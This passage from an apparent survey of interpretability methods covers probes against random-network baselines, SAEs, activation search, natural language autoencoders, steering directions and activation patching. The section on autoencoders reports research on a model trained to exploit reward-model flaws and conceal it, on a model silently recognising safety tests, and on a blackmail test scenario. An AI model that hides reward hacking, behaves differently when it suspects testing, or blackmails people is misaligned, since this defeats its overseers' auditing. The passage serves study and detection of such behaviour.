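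| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1 million | 26 | negligible | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 2.6 | 7% | 100 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.26 | 77% | 10 |

These figures are too optimistic for anything that comes in clusters, as topics do, because the 26 million activations came from only about 3,900 documents. If one document in 10,000 is about some subject and mentions it throughout, the subject might account for one token in 10,000, and the formula for independent tokens predicts 2,600 examples. But there is a 68 percent chance that none of the 3,900 documents is about that subject. Balasubramanian and Feizi had this problem with summaries of bills from the US Congress. Their collection contained so little legal text that no stored activation matched what the bills were about, and they had to add a small set of legal documents.

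Pool selection helps only if the researcher can find the examples quickly. An ordinary text search can find 20 occurrences of a rare word without running the model. But if the researcher knows the feature only as a direction in activation space, the model has to process all 20 million tokens to show where the feature is active. Running the model on 20 sentences written for the purpose would take 20 short forward passes, but to write them the researcher has to guess what the feature responds to, which is usually what they are trying to find out.

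### Probes that work on untrained networks

A probe can succeed because of what the probe itself has learned. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed *control tasks* to detect this. The researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random label and trains the probe to predict those labels from activations. A probe can do this well only by memorising each word's label. Suppose a probe identifies parts of speech with 95 percent accuracy, and a probe of the same kind gets 90 percent on random labels. The 95 percent is then weak evidence that the model represents grammar, since memorising words could account for most of it. A simpler probe that gets 94 percent on parts of speech and 60 percent on random labels would provide better evidence.

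A probe can also succeed because the property is easy to read off the input. Li and colleagues count a representation as learned only if no equally simple function of the input also recovers the property. This condition is stricter than it looks, because even simple counts of which words occur near each other contain a rough linear map of geography. A probe that finds geography in a language model may therefore be finding something that was already in the data.

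In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) turn this worry into a statistical test. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests.

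Their test trains the same kind of probe on $B$ copies of the network with fresh random weights. If $m$ of these copies do at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1+m}{B+1}.$$

One study tested linear probes on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. It averaged each layer's activations over each of 1,000 sentences, trained probes on these averages to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and compared the results with those from 20 copies of the network with random weights. Probes on every layer of the trained network did much better than random guessing, but on no layer did they do significantly better than probes on the random copies.

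A probe can do well on a random network because the network scrambles its input without destroying the information in it. Sentences containing "awful" still produce different activations from sentences containing "superb", and the probe can learn the difference.

The test is strict, though, because with 20 copies the smallest possible p-value is $1/21$, or 0.048, so a layer passes at the usual 5 percent level only if it beats all 20. The trained network's lead also grew in the later layers. BERT may well have learned something about sentiment that a larger test would detect.

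In a similar experiment on parts of speech, however, the middle layers of BERT still beat the random copies, though by much less than they beat the baseline of always guessing the most common tag. The third experiment tested whether a probe on Pythia-160m, a small language model, could predict a place's latitude and longitude from its name. Here the researchers kept the model's trained word embeddings (the vectors it starts from) and randomised only the layers after them. The embeddings alone already contained some geography, as Li and colleagues would expect, but the final layers of the trained model beat the random versions by about 25 standard deviations.

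The right baseline depends on what the probe is for. A probe used to flag angry customers only has to be accurate, even if a probe of a random network would work as well. But a claim that training taught the network about anger requires comparing the two.

SAEs have the same problem. As Méloux and colleagues report, Heap and colleagues found in 2025 that SAEs recover apparently interpretable features from transformers with random weights. Text has topics and styles whether or not the network uses them, and the activations of a random network preserve enough of these for a dictionary to pick them up. So a feature that can be given a sensible name is weak evidence that the network learned it.

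### Names based on the strongest examples

People usually label a neuron or an SAE feature by reading the passages that activate it most. In 2021 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" that this method can produce when applied to BERT. A neuron's top sentences seemed to share a clear theme in one dataset but a different theme in another.

The ten strongest passages out of a million are the top 0.001 percent, and they may differ from the other passages that activate the neuron. Suppose a neuron responds moderately to both song titles and football scores. Its top ten passages will all be song titles in a collection of music journalism, and all be scores in a collection of sports reports. A researcher who sees only one of these sets has no reason to doubt that the neuron responds to just that one kind of text. Reading passages from the middle of the neuron's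 activation range, and from several collections, would show more accurately what it responds to, but would take longer.

Balasubramanian and Feizi tested how well such names fit ten SAE features for Gemma-2-9B. Each feature had an automatically generated description, such as "references to JSON objects and their properties in programming contexts". Given one text that fit the description and one that didn't, the feature was more active on the one that fit about 70 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent. It did no better when the text that didn't fit was on a related subject (69 percent). These descriptions would mislead anyone who took them as statements of when the features are active.

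### Dictionaries that change from run to run

Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different features if they start from different random weights. This is a practical case of the identifiability problem from the previous section, since many dictionaries are possible and which one training finds depends on the random starting weights. For example, one run might produce a single feature for legal text, while another produces separate features for contracts and statutes.

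SAEs trained on general text may also have no clean feature for a concept that is rare in that text, even if the network represents the concept clearly. A missing feature is therefore poor evidence that the network lacks the concept. Features that appear in several training runs are more trustworthy, but checking for them means training several SAEs, and a feature could also recur because the training method tends to produce it.

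Some researchers have responded by going back to single neurons, which are already part of the network and so don't require a second round of training. The standard counterexample is a neuron in an early image model that responded to both cats' faces and car fronts. Much of the field concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts together when they run out of neurons. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field misread this evidence. He blames weak tools and the architecture of InceptionV1, the image model that early work relied on. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but he finds that 99 to 100 percent are after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data.

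Cammarata calls his essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis. He works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and also worked on the companion study of language models. That study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), finds that neurons in language models, too, are active on few inputs and that short descriptions predict their behaviour.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether neurons are useful as well as readable. They chose neurons without labelled examples, based on the passages that activate each neuron and what it contributes to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. That is a respectable result for a method that needs no training. Using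 neurons also avoids the instability between runs, but it doesn't solve the problem of naming, because the illusion that Bolukbasi and colleagues described was about neurons.

### Searching stored activations

An SAE compresses a large collection of activations into a dictionary. Balasubramanian and Feizi ask whether this has any advantage over keeping the activations and searching them. They compare their search method, HARP, with SAEs and with an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about an activation inserted into its input.

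HARP gives a language model a few tools and access to the 26 million stored activations, but withholds the text behind the activation it has to explain. The model starts by retrieving the stored activations most similar to the target and reading the text around them. If several passages are about music, for example, it averages their activations to get a direction for music, removes that direction from the target and searches again. If the new results are no longer about music, it accepts the concept and repeats the process with those results.

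In the first test, each method had to identify a passage's five main concepts from the average activation over that passage, which was either a bill summary or a short Wikipedia text. A language model judged the answers against the passage and against concepts that people had listed. HARP did best on both. The oracle's later answers were near-duplicates of earlier ones 24 percent of the time on the bills and 31 percent of the time on Wikipedia.

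The other tests had more definite answers:

| Task | HARP's method | HARP | Activation oracle | SAE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detect a given concept (0.5 is chance) | Contrasting sentences it wrote | 0.892 | 0.877 | 0.704 |
| The same, against texts on related subjects only | Contrasting sentences it wrote | 0.856 | 0.756 | 0.693 |
| Guess the secret word a model was trained to hint at | One search | 73% | 80% | 51% |
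| Tell which gender a model was trained to assume its user has | Contrasting sentences it wrote | 94% | 91% | 72% |

In three of the four rows, HARP built pairs of sentences that differed in the concept, ran the model on them and used the mean difference as a probe, with no search. Those wins are therefore evidence for constructed inputs, despite what the paper's title suggests. The largest win is also uncertain, because each of the ten concepts had only two to eight texts on related subjects.

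The secret-word task is the real test of retrieval, and the oracle beat HARP on it, although the abstract lists the task among HARP's successes. Still, a single search with no training achieved most of the oracle's score. A closely related guess, such as "fire" for "flame", counted as correct. Balasubramanian and Feizi take this as evidence that the oracle mostly retrieves patterns from its training data, and describe trained readers in general as "lossy" databases.

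That seems plausible for tasks like these, because the secret words were ones like "ship", "moon" and "gold", which appear in any large collection of text. Search can return only stored text, but these words are so common that the tasks could hardly have shown an advantage for a reader that can do more. Balasubramanian and Feizi themselves call for benchmarks that retrieval cannot solve.

### Translating activations into text

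The tool from the Russian example, a *natural language autoencoder*, comes closer to such a test. The first of its two language models receives an activation $h$ and writes a description $z$ of a few short paragraphs. The second receives only $z$ and produces a reconstruction $\hat h$. Both are trained to make $\|h - \hat h\|^2$ small. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success as the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average activation. Both models are first trained on summaries written by another language model, which brings the fraction to 0.3 or 0.4. Further training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

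This procedure does not reward descriptions for being true, and many of the statements in them are false. In tests on ordinary text, the rate of false statements was substantial and stayed about the same throughout training. Most errors were close to the truth. For example, one description for a passage about Korean historical records named a specific chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Statements about general themes were right more often than statements about details, and statements were more likely to be true if they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens.

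Researchers care most about statements on what the model was planning or what it took the user to want, but they can't check these by reading the passage, as they can with statements about the passage itself. The model that writes the descriptions may also add inferences of its own that the activation doesn't contain, which a linear probe has much less scope to do.

The best evidence that these descriptions go beyond retrieval comes from an auditing game. The game used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had read fabricated documents about 52 flaws shared by the reward models that grade answers during training. Further training had taught it to exploit most of these flaws and to conceal this, which led to odd behaviours such as putting chocolate in recipes. The auditor, another language model, had to find the common cause of these behaviours. In earlier work, auditors with an SAE succeeded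 if the SAE's training data included the fabricated documents, and failed otherwise. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention the worry that such an SAE is little more than a complicated search engine for incriminating text.

This time both the SAE and the autoencoder learned only from general text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors with the autoencoder found the cause in 12 to 15 percent of attempts without access to the training data, and auditors with other tools in less than 3 percent. Some descriptions named the fictitious study. A search through stored general text could not have returned that name because the text didn't contain it.

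But the researchers had built the autoencoder from copies of the model under audit, so it had already been trained on the fabricated documents. The name may have come from the autoencoder's own weights, prompted by less specific information in the activation. This possibility matters a good deal to someone who wants to know what that activation represents, though not to an auditor who only wants to find the problem.

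The researchers used active methods to check claims that had no ground truth. The descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 often recognized safety tests as tests without saying so. If so, such descriptions should become rarer when a test is made more realistic. The researchers had a language model rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. For each evaluation, the descriptions mentioned testing as often as before or less often, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise. Steering the model towards or away from the idea of being tested also changed the descriptions in the expected direction.

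Reading activations this way takes a lot of computation. Each activation requires about 500 tokens of description, so a 10,000-token transcript would require five million. Researchers therefore read only selected parts of long transcripts, which means they can again miss rare events. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, it sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, but the researchers translated only 50 randomly chosen tokens per transcript and often missed those statements.

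Anthropic nevertheless relies on such tools more than it did. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the company's interpretability team has shifted from its long-standing aim of fully explaining how networks work to research that can help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output reveals less. The company already runs monitors based on translating activations into text, but the team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

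## Experiments comparing reading a concept with steering it

Steering methods often use the direction in activation space that a trained probe learns. But the direction that detects a concept best may be a weak way to change the model's behaviour, for a reason that brain researchers worked out before large language models existed.

### Filters and patterns

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives a simple example. One electrode records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second recording from the first leaves the signal. The best classifier therefore has weights (1, −1), which give the electrode without the signal as much weight as the one with it. A surgeon who used these weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue. Haufe and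 colleagues call the weights that extract a signal a *filter*, and the strengths with which the signal appears in each channel, here (1, 0), a *pattern*.

A probe is a filter and a mean difference is a pattern. Suppose an activation has just two coordinates, $h_1$ and $h_2$. When a text has some property, $h_1$ is higher by 1 on average and $h_2$ is no different, so the mean difference is $\Delta\mu = (1, 0)$. Among texts with the property, and among texts without it, each coordinate has variance 1 and the two have a covariance of 0.9. On its own, $h_2$ is useless for detecting the property. But most of the random variation in $h_1$ also appears in $h_2$, so a detector can subtract it. If the activations are normally distributed, the best linear detector is

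$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu = \frac{1}{0.19}\,(1,\,-0.9),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix within each group of texts. This direction is about 42 degrees away from the mean difference.

The score $h_1 - 0.9h_2$ still differs by 1 on average between the two groups, but its variance is $1 + 0.81 - 1.62 = 0.19$. The two averages are therefore 2.29 standard deviations apart, compared with 1 for $h_1$ alone. A common measure of detection is AUROC, the probability that a random text with the property scores higher than a random one without it. For normal distributions, AUROC equals $\Phi(d'/\sqrt2)$, where $d'$ is the separation in standard deviations and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 0.95 for the detector and 0.76 for the mean difference.

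Multiplying the detector by the covariance matrix gives back the mean difference:

$$\Sigma\,(1,\,-0.9) = (1 - 0.81,\; 0.9 - 0.9) = (0.19,\, 0).$$

Haufe and colleagues recommend this conversion for interpreting the weights of a linear classifier. In one of their examples, the best classifier puts twice as much weight on a channel with no information about the task as on the informative one. The conversion correctly gives the uninformative channel a value of zero.

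Steering with the mean difference moves the activations of a typical text without the property to those of a typical text with it. Steering with the detector raises $h_1$ and lowers $h_2$, although in natural data the two tend to rise and fall together. The effect on the output depends on what the later layers compute, which these two vectors don't determine. The table gives the effect of steering with each vector, scaled to length one, for three possible networks.

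| Output of the later layers | Does it naturally depend on the property? | Push along the mean difference | Push along the detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $h_1$ | Yes | 1 | 0.74 |
| $h_1 - 0.9h_2$ | Yes | 1 | 1.35 |
| $-h_2$ | No | 0 | 0.67 |

So the difference between filters and patterns explains how the direction that best detects a concept can be poor for steering it, but it doesn't guarantee that the mean difference steers better. If the later layers subtract the shared noise, as in the second row, the detector's direction is the better one for steering.

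In the last row, steering along a direction that detects the property very well changes the network's output, even though that output has no natural connection with the property. Successful steering therefore shows that a direction has an effect, but not that the model uses the direction, or the property, when nobody is steering.

### A family of directions at a fixed side effect

Much of the early evidence concerned truthfulness. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) reports that Kenneth Li and colleagues in 2023 and Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark in 2024 compared trained probes with the mean difference and found that the mean difference can steer better. Those experiments compared two fixed directions at a chosen strength. In such a comparison, one direction can steer better just because it disturbs the model more.

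Sadeghi and Becker instead compare a continuous range of directions,

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu,$$

where $\Sigma_W$ is the within-class covariance. A small $\lambda$ gives a detector that corrects for shared noise, and a very large $\lambda$ gives the mean difference. In the two-coordinate example, the angle to the mean difference is 42 degrees at $\lambda = 0$, 24 degrees at $\lambda = 1$ and 5 degrees at $\lambda = 10$. They measure $\lambda$ in units of $\tau$, the average within-class variance per dimension, which is 1 in that example.

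The $\lambda I$ term is also needed in practice. For an activation with 4,000 dimensions, the mean difference has 4,000 entries, while the covariance matrix has about eight million separate ones. Sadeghi and Becker estimated both from 2,944 labelled answers for truthfulness and 1,000 reviews for sentiment. With so few examples, the covariance matrix can't be inverted without this term, so the smallest values of $\lambda$ don't give the ideal detector.

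The experiments covered 14 directions in each of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. The truthfulness test used the questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, and measured how far steering raised the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to the most likely false one. The sentiment test gave the model the first 24 words of a Yelp review followed by "Overall, the experience was" and measured the shift from words like "terrible" to words like "great".

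To keep the comparison fair, they also measured how much each direction changed the model's next-token predictions on 200 unrelated Wikipedia sentences, using the average Kullback–Leibler divergence. They then compared each direction at the strength that produced the same small change.

In all six combinations of model and concept, the directions that detected the concept best had $\lambda$ near $\tau$, while those that steered best were closer to the mean difference, with $\lambda$ between $10\tau$ and $316\tau$. The best detectors had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. For truthfulness, the direction at $\lambda = \tau$ steered only 21 to 64 percent as strongly as the mean difference. Gemma's mean difference for truthfulness had the lowest AUROC, 0.60, which is barely better than chance, but it steered well.

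Most of these results follow if we assume that the model responds only to the part of a push that lies along the mean difference, like the network in the first row of the table above. The cosine between the directions at $\tau$ and the mean difference is between 0.25 and 0.46, and the limit on side effects allows pushes along them to be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong, so they should steer weakly. For truthfulness in Llama and Qwen, the predicted effects are close to the measured ones. For sentiment in the same two models, intermediate directions steered better than predicted, so some movement at right angles to the mean difference must also matter there.

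Sadeghi and Becker then repeated the experiment at ten depths in each model. The best directions for steering lay closer to the mean difference than the best directions for reading did in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was an early layer of Llama where the mean difference did not steer truthfulness at all. They counted a case even if the two ranges of near-best directions overlapped, as long as the steering range extended further towards the mean difference, but in 55 of the 59 cases the ranges did not overlap. The result also held when they rotated activations towards a direction instead of adding it, in the four of six cases where rotation could produce the same side effect.

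This comparison separates passive from active evidence well because every direction comes from the same recorded activations. Recordings alone were enough to rank the directions by how well they detect a concept. Ranking them by how well they steer it took interventions at six strengths for each of 14 directions, or 84 steered runs over the test items for each model and concept. The simple assumption about the mean difference suggests that fewer runs would often be enough, since it requires the side-effect measurements but only one measurement of steering.

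### Where the best lever moves

The finding that reading and steering favor different directions is more robust than the estimate of which direction steers best. In the main sentiment experiment, intermediate directions steered 27 to 56 percent more strongly than the mean difference on held-out reviews. But the probes used up to 120 words of each review, while the steering prompts contained only 24 words plus the closing phrase. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same text for both, most of the gain disappeared. The table shows the best direction's effect as a multiple of the mean difference's effect. The best direction was chosen on one set of held-out items and tested on another.

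| Concept | Model | Different texts for probing and steering | Matched texts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truthfulness | Llama | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 1.27 | 0.99 |

The 1.87 for Gemma is less impressive than it looks, because it comes mostly from the mean difference becoming less effective. Matching the texts meant dropping an instruction from the truthfulness prompt, which cut the effect of Gemma's mean difference from 0.56 to 0.19. The best direction for steering truthfulness also varied with depth. No intermediate direction beat the mean difference by the required 10 percent at the layers used in the main experiment, but in all three models some did at other layers.

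Finding the direction that steers the model most strongly therefore requires testing candidates at the layer and on the kind of prompt where they will be used. The mean difference is a reasonable default because it was rarely far from the best in these experiments and requires no choice of $\lambda$.

### Carrying directions to another model

Sadeghi and Becker also tested whether a direction found in one model works in another. They fitted linear maps between the models' activations on neutral text. A steering vector $\delta$ is a displacement, so if $M$ maps model A's activations to model B's, $\delta$ in A becomes $M\delta$ in B. A probe $w$ from A scores A's activations, so using it on an activation $h_B$ from B requires first mapping $h_B$ back to A with a reverse map $R$. The score is then $w\cdot(Rh_B) = (R^\top w)\cdot h_B$, so the equivalent probe in B is $R^\top w$.

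Six ordered pairs of models and two concepts gave 12 cases. Transferred probes kept 81 to 91 percent of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe. Transferred mean differences kept 44 to 93 percent of the steering effect. In 11 of the 12 cases, the mean difference kept a smaller percentage than the probe did.

This is weaker evidence than the result within models. AUROC flattens out near 1, so a probe can lose much of its separation and still score well. Measured by $d'$, the probes kept 65 to 79 percent of their separation, and the count falls from 11 cases to 9. The maps also fitted text about the two concepts worse than neutral text, so they may account for some of the lost steering. Nine cases were inconclusive by the thresholds Sadeghi and Becker set in advance.

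The sentiment vectors carried from Llama and Qwen into Gemma were almost perpendicular to Gemma's own mean difference, with cosines of −0.17 and −0.02, but had about 70 percent of its effect when used for steering. Like the pair of sentiment vectors that Venkatesh and Kurapath found in Llama, these vectors show that successful steering is poor evidence that a vector is *the* direction in which the model represents sentiment. Sadeghi and Becker suggest that most of the length of Gemma's own mean difference lies along directions that have little to do with the concept.

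### Steering a model to say "I don't know"

Sadeghi and Becker also asked each model 4,000 factual questions and allowed it to answer "I don't know". They sampled several answers per question and computed the mean difference between questions with no correct sampled answer and questions with at least one. Steering towards the "no correct answer" side made the models decline more of the questions they had got wrong, though mainly those where their wrong answers had varied.

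| Model | Uncertain errors, mean difference | Uncertain errors, random direction | Confident errors, mean difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama | +44 points | +7 points | +5 points |
| Qwen | +30 points | +9 points | +4 points |
| Gemma | +18 points | +1 point | +2 points |

The random direction had the same side effect on neutral text. Such controls matter because almost any disturbance will change an answer that the model barely prefers. In Qwen, steering in the random direction produced nearly a third of the increase on uncertain errors.

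The rest of the effect is specific to the direction, but what the direction represents is less clear. The model had already declined between 68 and 92 percent of the questions with no correct answer. The mean difference may therefore represent "about to decline" more than "doesn't know", and steering would succeed either way. Steering also retrieved few facts. When an answer was wrong but a correct one had appeared among the samples, steering corrected it 11, 3 and 3 percent of the time in the three models, compared with 6, 6 and 9 percent for the random direction.

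### AxBench

Researchers can also steer with SAE features, learned vectors, fine-tuning or a prompt. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared many such methods on two tasks: detecting a concept in a text and making a model include the concept in its replies. It used two layers each of Google's Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer, which were automatically generated descriptions of SAE features.

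For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 training replies that included it, and 72 of Gemma's replies to unrelated instructions served as examples without it. The mean difference between the two sets therefore reflects both the concept and how the two models write. The detection test partly controls for this with harder negative examples, in which GPT-4o-mini used a related word in another sense. In the steering test, some of the steering may change the model's style instead of introducing the concept.

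To score steering, another language model gave every reply 0, 1 or 2 points each for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes it zero.

On detection, the mean difference was among the best methods and SAEs were not competitive. According to Sadeghi and Becker, the benchmark's trained probes and mean differences detected concepts about equally well but differed as levers. On steering, prompting did best and fine-tuning came next, with SAEs again far behind. These are the scores for Gemma-2-9B, along with later results from Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*:

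| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning that edits activations) | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning that adds small weight matrices) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained to detect and steer) | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Mean difference | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE feature, as reported by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE feature, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
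| The same, keeping only features with high output scores | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The mean difference steered poorly on AxBench, although it was the better steering direction in most of Sadeghi and Becker's tests. The tasks are very different. In their experiment, a small shift in the probability of the next word can count as strong steering, while AxBench requires a fluent reply that includes an arbitrary concept and still answers the question.

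The best direction for detecting a concept may differ from the best one for steering it, but ReFT-r1 shows that one direction can do both reasonably well. Wu and colleagues trained it both to detect a concept in text and to make the model produce replies that contain the concept. It was competitive with the best methods at detection and beat LoRA at steering on layer 20.

Prompting's lead matters for controlling a model but less for interpretability, because developers train these models to follow instructions, and a successful prompt doesn't help identify what a direction represents.

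### Features that respond and features that act

The concept labels in AxBench came mostly from the texts that activate each SAE feature. Arad and colleagues argue that this is the wrong basis for choosing which feature to steer with, because some features mainly respond to the input and others mainly change the output. They measure both properties with the same list of 20 tokens for each feature. To get the list, they multiply the feature's vector by the matrix that turns final activations into logits and take the tokens with the highest logits.

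A feature's *input score* is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. Its *output score* is based on the probability and rank of the list's highest-ranked token when the model runs on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", with the feature made very active.

One feature in layer 8 of Gemma-2 responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is almost zero. Turning it up had no useful effect, and at high strength the model began repeating "school", as if each previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Its list consists of forms of the word "hair", and turning it up made the model write about a girl whose hair was a mess.

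In samples of 100 features per layer, features in the first half of the model tended to have high input scores, and those in the last third tended to have high output scores. Few features scored high on both. Features in the layers between usually scored low on both.

A model can use a feature that has a low output score. Later layers could make heavy use of an early feature for "primary" in determining what kind of school or election a text is about. The feature would still fail the test, which measures only whether it promotes its own words after an unrelated prompt. Steering can therefore mislead both by changing outputs along directions that the model doesn't normally use and by failing on features that it does use.

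Arad and colleagues credit better feature selection for raising the AxBench results to between two and slightly over three times the original ones when they selected features by output score. But their rerun without selection also scored higher than the original, perhaps because they sampled different instructions or because the judge's ratings are unstable. Compared with that rerun, selection improved the score by 86 percent at layer 20 and 21 percent at layer 31. The selected features also cover only some of the 500 concepts, which may have been easier ones, whereas the competing methods' scores are averages over all 500.

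Even so, the output score needs only one forward pass per feature and no labelled examples, and it identifies better features for steering than a search for activating text does.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, blame the labels more than the features. They relabelled SAE features for Gemma-2-9B using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each feature and tag, they measured how well the feature's activity on a post predicted the tag. They then removed rare tags and any features with very low output scores, and kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs per forum. They chose the steering strength separately for each feature, using 400 steered replies per feature.

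On several forums, the selected features steered about as well as the LoRA baseline in AxBench, though not as well as prompting. Part of the improvement comes from simpler concepts, since prompting also scored higher on the new labels. But SAEs mostly closed the gap with prompting in how well replies included the concept, which simpler concepts alone wouldn't explain.

More surprisingly, leaving out the output score made only a modest difference. Features that Jørgensen and Hansen had chosen just by matching their activity to tags on natural posts steered the model well. This is hard to reconcile with Arad and colleagues' view that activating text is nearly useless for finding such features. One of the two layers tested was layer 17 of 42, in the part of the model where output scores are typically near zero. A feature there may steer towards dinosaurs by influencing later layers, without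 directly promoting the words on its list.

So natural data with good labels can be enough to find features that steer a model, at least among the best 50 candidates. Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer Llama-3.1-8B well with the same method, and describe feature steering as a form of controlled damage. When they amplified a feature for alcohol and asked how to say "good evening" in French, the model answered correctly and then advised the user to drink responsibly.

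SAEs also contain both the filters and the patterns that Haufe and colleagues distinguish. The encoder, which computes how active each feature is, works as a set of filters, and the decoder, which rebuilds the activation, contains the patterns. Jørgensen and Hansen therefore expect decoder vectors to represent features more cleanly than encoder vectors do. People who call both kinds of vector "the feature" can easily lose track of which one an experiment tested.

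### Describing features by their effects

If a feature's causes and effects can differ, a description should cover both. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that responds to competitive situations in business and promotes words related to war. Together, the inputs and outputs suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone.

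They compared the usual descriptions, based on the texts that most activate a feature, with two kinds based on output. One uses the tokens that the feature's vector promotes when projected directly onto the vocabulary, as in Arad and colleagues' lists. This takes a single matrix multiplication. The other amplifies the feature on 32 short random prompts and uses the tokens whose logits change most.

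Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether a description matched the inputs that activate a feature by having a language model write five sentences that should activate it and five that should not. To test whether the description matched the feature's effect on outputs, they steered the model with that feature and with two random features. A judge then had to pick which of the three sets of texts fitted the description, with a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly.

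For SAE features in Gemma-2's residual stream, descriptions based on activating text passed the output test 49 percent of the time, compared with 57 and 55 percent for the two output-based kinds. Activating text generally worked better on the input test, and combining all the methods generally gave the best results on both tests. The researchers compared 100 features by hand and found that the descriptions based on activating text and on promoted tokens were clearly similar for only 41. The output test is fair for somebody who plans to steer, but it can't show which effects a feature has at its ordinary strength, because it uses amplified features.

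Gur-Arieh and colleagues also used the output-based descriptions to examine "dead" features, which had never activated on the text researchers had run through the model. They took 1,850 of these from SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and tried 1,600 prompts on each. A language model wrote 150 of the prompts from the feature's description, and the rest were random combinations of tokens associated with the feature. Of the 1,850 features, 576 activated on at least one prompt, 491 of them from the residual stream and 85 from the model's other layers.

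Constructed inputs clearly succeeded here, since more text of the same kind might have taken a very long time to activate these features. But only 70 of the 576 activated on a written sentence. For 423 of the 576, the successful prompt was the marker that opens every text, followed by a single token. The features can therefore activate, but a one-token text is unusual input, and they may still play no part in how the model processes real documents.

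## Experiments that overwrite internal states

Steering pushes an activation along a direction, and the experimenter has to choose both the direction and the strength. Activation patching instead copies in a value that the model computed on another input, so the experimenter doesn't have to guess a strength. Patching is the usual test of whether a model uses the information at a particular place. But the patched state as a whole may still be one that no input produces, and much of the research on patching is about when that matters.

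### Patching one pair of prompts

In the earlier example, an activation from a run on "The Louvre is in" replaces the matching one in a run on "The Colosseum is in". To score the patch, the experimenter records the logit difference $LD$, which is the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome", in the patched run and in an unpatched run on each prompt. A common score is

$$R = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{Colosseum}}}{LD_{\text{Louvre}} - LD_{\text{Colosseum}}}.$$

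The score is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if the model now prefers "Paris" as strongly as it does on the Louvre prompt. If the logit difference is 5 on the Louvre prompt, −3 on the Colosseum prompt and 1 after the patch, the score is $4/8 = 0.5$. One pair of prompts may be unusual, so researchers average over many pairs and ideally report a confidence interval.

Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logits to probabilities because probabilities exaggerate effects near a tipping point. If "Paris" and "Rome" are the only possible answers, raising the logit difference between them from −6 to −3 raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.2 to 5 percent, while an equal increase from −1.5 to 1.5 raises it from 18 to 82 percent. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) also recommends the logit difference, partly because it can reveal components that make the correct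 answer less likely.

The direction of the patch also determines what the experiment tests. Copying an activation from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run tests whether it is sufficient to produce "Paris", while copying from the Colosseum run into the Louvre run tests whether the original activation was necessary. If two components each supply the landmark's location and either is enough alone, the first test will find both and the second will find neither. If both must supply it, the first test will find neither and the second will find both.

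Some researchers ablate a component instead, for example by setting its output to zero. Ablation requires no second prompt, but *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, warns that zeros are outside the natural distribution by construction. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching over ablation in most situations.

### Learning which part to swap

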